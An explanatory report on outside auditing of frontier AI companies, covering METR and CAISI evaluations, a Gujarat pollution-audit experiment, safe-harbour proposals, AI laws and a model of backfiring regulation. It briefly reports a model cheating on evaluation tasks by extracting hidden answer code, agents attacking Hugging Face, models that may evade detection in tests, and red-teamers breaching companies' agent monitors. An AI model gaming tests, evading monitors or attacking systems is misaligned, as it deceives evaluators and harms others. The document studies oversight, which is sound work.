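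Its American counterpart was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned it into the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Abdu and Jacobs recount. CAISI still looks for security flaws. In July 2025 its staff found two previously unknown weaknesses that could have let an attacker take over a user's session in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

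METR's work shows that a headline number can leave out a lot. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

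| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tests can measure |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of other models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores OpenAI provided. An independent evaluation can therefore depend in part on the developer's own tests.

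METR also reviews companies' arguments, which is closer to what a conference reviewer does. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, based partly on an internal survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, and accepted it only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

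Finding this kind of fault requires access that few outsiders get. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists material that METR had retained from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of that earlier report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had already given METR redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

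Outside testing has clearly added facts that developers' own accounts lacked, but it has had a smaller observed effect on what developers do. OpenAI repaired two flaws, and METR expected Anthropic to revise its report. There seems to be no public case in which an outside tester's objection alone stopped a release.

### Why an invited tester may go easy

A testing firm hired by a developer wants to be hired again. A non-profit that takes no fee and a government institute with no legal right of access still need the developer to invite them back. Testers may also hope to work for the developer one day. These pressures can affect results even if no one lies, because a tester can choose a gentler question or describe a bad result more cautiously.

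A company can keep some control over what outside testers publish, as OpenAI did with METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

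METR has published criticism of both companies, which is evidence that it isn't lenient with them. But readers can't judge this from published reports alone, because the reports wouldn't include a conclusion that a company had blocked.

One partial remedy is for testers to state whether a company removed anything important from their report. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what was noted in the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a similar statement. Such statements cover what testers saw but couldn't publish, but not records that the company never showed them.

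Time can limit testers as much as secrecy does. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who all work for AI safety non-profits, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Semafor reports that they found roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files. That was too much to read in six days, so they had to choose what to look at.

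### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody has measured how much such pressures bias AI testing. The best evidence on what happens when a company pays its own auditor comes from another industry.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of these plants choose and pay a private firm to do the audit. The written rules look strict, since a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its certification for a false report.

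In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the audit system worked badly anyway. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. Their reported readings clustered just below the legal limit.

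Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
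- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than the new system attracting more honest auditors.

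The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the audits, and auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned at random.

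### What would carry over to AI

An AI regulator could copy most of this design by charging every large developer a fee, choosing the auditor itself and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Rechecking should be easier than in Gujarat, because a plant's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the auditor tested.

Random rechecks are less likely to catch a dishonest auditor when there are few AI developers to audit. If a regulator rechecks each report with a probability of 20%, an auditor that falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but an auditor that falsifies two has a 36% chance. To reach 89% with two falsified reports, the regulator would have to recheck about two-thirds of all reports.

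AI also has fewer qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms audited the study's plants in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it needed. METR's list of publications for 2026, up to 5 November, contains eight tests or reviews that each cover one company's models, monitoring or risk reports. Six cover Anthropic and two cover OpenAI, both among the companies that the Future of Life Institute graded highest. When testing is voluntary, testers spend their limited time on the companies that invite them, which may be the ones that need testing least.

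Scarcity also causes delay. Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, could have requested an outside review of the report but hadn't. METR published reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November, when the report's newest information was more than three months old.

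Cost is a weaker objection to outside audits for large companies than for small ones. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, which is a lot for a non-profit but little next to the revenue of the largest developers. A $5 million audit would take 0.025% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion and 1% of the revenue of one with $500 million, and it might cost more than a start-up has. For large companies, any delay from the audit may be more expensive than the fee.

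Companies also reasonably worry about sharing secrets with outside testers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But an outside tester that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so having its staff work on a company's premises may be safer than sending them the files.

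The hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy in AI is the legal limit on pollution. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges that checked them used the same equipment and procedures, and everyone knew which readings broke the law. The experiment made auditors lie less about a measurement that was already sound. An honest audit of a poor measurement, such as a test that detects refusals only by matching phrases, could do harm if it led customers to trust the result more.

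An auditor can avoid this by examining the argument as well as the numbers, as METR did with Anthropic's survey. That requires more skill, and the result is harder to recheck because two competent reviewers may read the same argument differently.

### Researchers nobody invited

Testers who don't ask a company for permission still risk having their accounts suspended or, in principle, being sued. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is what testing for jailbreaks involves.

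Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research that follows rules for responsibly disclosing flaws. They would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, and perhaps let universities or other independent bodies approve applicants. Without an outside body, companies could give access mainly to researchers they liked.

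The idea of outside testing comes from computer security, where many companies invite outsiders to report flaws. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. In 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from copyright law that would have covered tests of AI for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office recommended against it, mainly because the obstacles they described came from companies' terms and account suspensions, which copyright law doesn't control.

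The main objection to a safe harbour is that a criminal can also claim to be doing research. Requiring researchers to register, report serious flaws privately and avoid real victims would exclude most abuse, but also some people who need to stay anonymous. If the safe harbour is only a voluntary promise, a company can withdraw it after an embarrassing paper. A law would be more reliable, but so far lawmakers have done more for employees. California's SB 53, for instance, protects certain staff who report serious dangers, but not outside testers.

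### Laws in force and laws to come

The main American and European rules differ in whether they require disclosure or an actual outside check.

| Rule | Main requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report serious incidents | Since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks of the most capable models, document them, and report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
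| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | From 2028 |

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. A company's report on a new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. Companies normally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

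SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but lets it choose the tests. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic's new scaling policy dropped the pledge to pause. A company that fears fines may also write vaguer commitments because they are harder to break.

There isn't much evidence yet that SB 53 has improved disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's grades for American companies didn't improve overall between its winter 2025 and summer 2026 reports. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because the grades cover many things besides disclosure and the institute stopped collecting evidence for the summer report five months after the law took effect.

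Reporting incidents may be more useful than describing tests, because some harms appear only in use. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of an American database of suspected vaccine side effects, which helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart. The authorities then added a warning and adjusted the dosage for boys and young men. A similar database of AI incidents could show which tests had missed failures that later occurred.

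The European Commission has stronger powers than California. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new for anyone to judge their effect on testing, but they could affect behaviour even if no company is fined, because a company that expects an inspection has a reason to keep proper records.

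A voluntary EU code of practice helps companies show that they comply with the law. It calls for developers of the riskiest models to use independent outside evaluators, but exempts those that have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The exemption is reasonable while experts are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to search thoroughly.

New York's rules are similar to California's but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the date they take effect. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, and California also passed auditing laws in 2026. These audits haven't happened yet, so they can't have improved published tests, although companies may already be preparing for them.

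An auditor who came once a year would also mostly examine models that the company had already replaced. OpenAI, for example, went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra between July and early December 2026. Annual audits therefore make more sense for a company's procedures, such as who can stop a release and whether the company keeps records of tests it doesn't publish.

### The promises of September 2026

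On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for evaluators from other organisations to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

METR had already tried temporary placements at AI companies. In March, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that one employee each from METR and Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI for three weeks and found new weaknesses. These placements show that outsiders with inside access can find faults quickly, but not how a permanent arrangement would work.

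Outside evaluators have a good technical reason to work inside AI companies. METR argues that if future models misbehave less in tests, they may have become better behaved or only better at avoiding detection. A test before release can't settle which, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions. Rotating evaluators regularly and giving them the right to publish without the company's approval would reduce that risk.

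On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire auditors, so the effects of the audits aren't yet known.

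The accord adds auditors but leaves out most of what made auditors honest in the Gujarat experiment. It sets no penalties, and nothing in Gan's description suggests that it assigns auditors at random, pays them centrally or rechecks their work. Its signatories will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Shared standards could help with lock-in, because a company that adopts a harsher test alone looks worse than its rivals. However, Gan notes that such meetings may raise competition concerns.

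Gan also uses a model of three competing companies to examine whether audits would slow the race between them. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to 53.6%. It would not fall further partly because companies would respond by putting more into capability research as well. With the same share for safety and a binding limit on capability research, the risk would be 4.1%.

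These percentages come from a scenario, not a forecast. The direction is plausible as long as an audit never delays a release. The accord doesn't require companies to wait for a satisfactory audit before launching a model. If it did, audits would limit how quickly they could do so.

### Can a weak rule make AI less safe?

Some economists and computer scientists worry that a weak law could be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen when one company makes a general model and another turns it into a product such as a medical chatbot.

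In their simplest version, the base developer brings the model to safety level x, and the adapter raises it to y. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals y. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two split the revenue equally,

base developer's profit = y/2 − x²

adapter's profit = y/2 − (y − x)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, because adding more would cost the company more than it would earn. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50.

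If a law requires the adapter to reach a safety level of at least 0.40, the base developer can stop working on safety, because the adapter must make up the difference. The base developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves its whole safety cost of 0.0625, so its profit rises. The adapter earns much less than before, but still more than it would by leaving the market. Safety falls to 0.40 from a level that was well above that before the law.

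| Legal minimum | Base developer adds | Final safety | Base developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Adapter 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Adapter 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Base developer 0.50, adapter 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

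With an equal split, the law backfires for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, the base developer prefers not to change its behavior, and above it, the law raises safety. Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split and prove that whenever both companies get a share, some weak rule backfires.

The last row is more hopeful: strict rules on both companies double the level of safety, and both earn more than they would without regulation. They couldn't get this result through a simple agreement, because once the base developer had spent its money, the adapter would gain by doing less than it had promised. A law makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

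The laws in California, New York, Illinois and Europe place their main duties for frontier models on the base developer, so this isn't a good argument against them. It is a better argument against regulating only the products that other firms build with general models and leaving the models themselves alone. The model also assumes that an adapter can replace any safety work the base developer skips, but a travel agency that can restrict what its chatbot talks about still can't retrain a model that has learned to deceive its testers.

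Laufer and colleagues also assume that the regulator can measure safety exactly. If the test is weak, companies could meet even the strict rule in the last row by training for the test, and the product's real safety could be well below 1.00.
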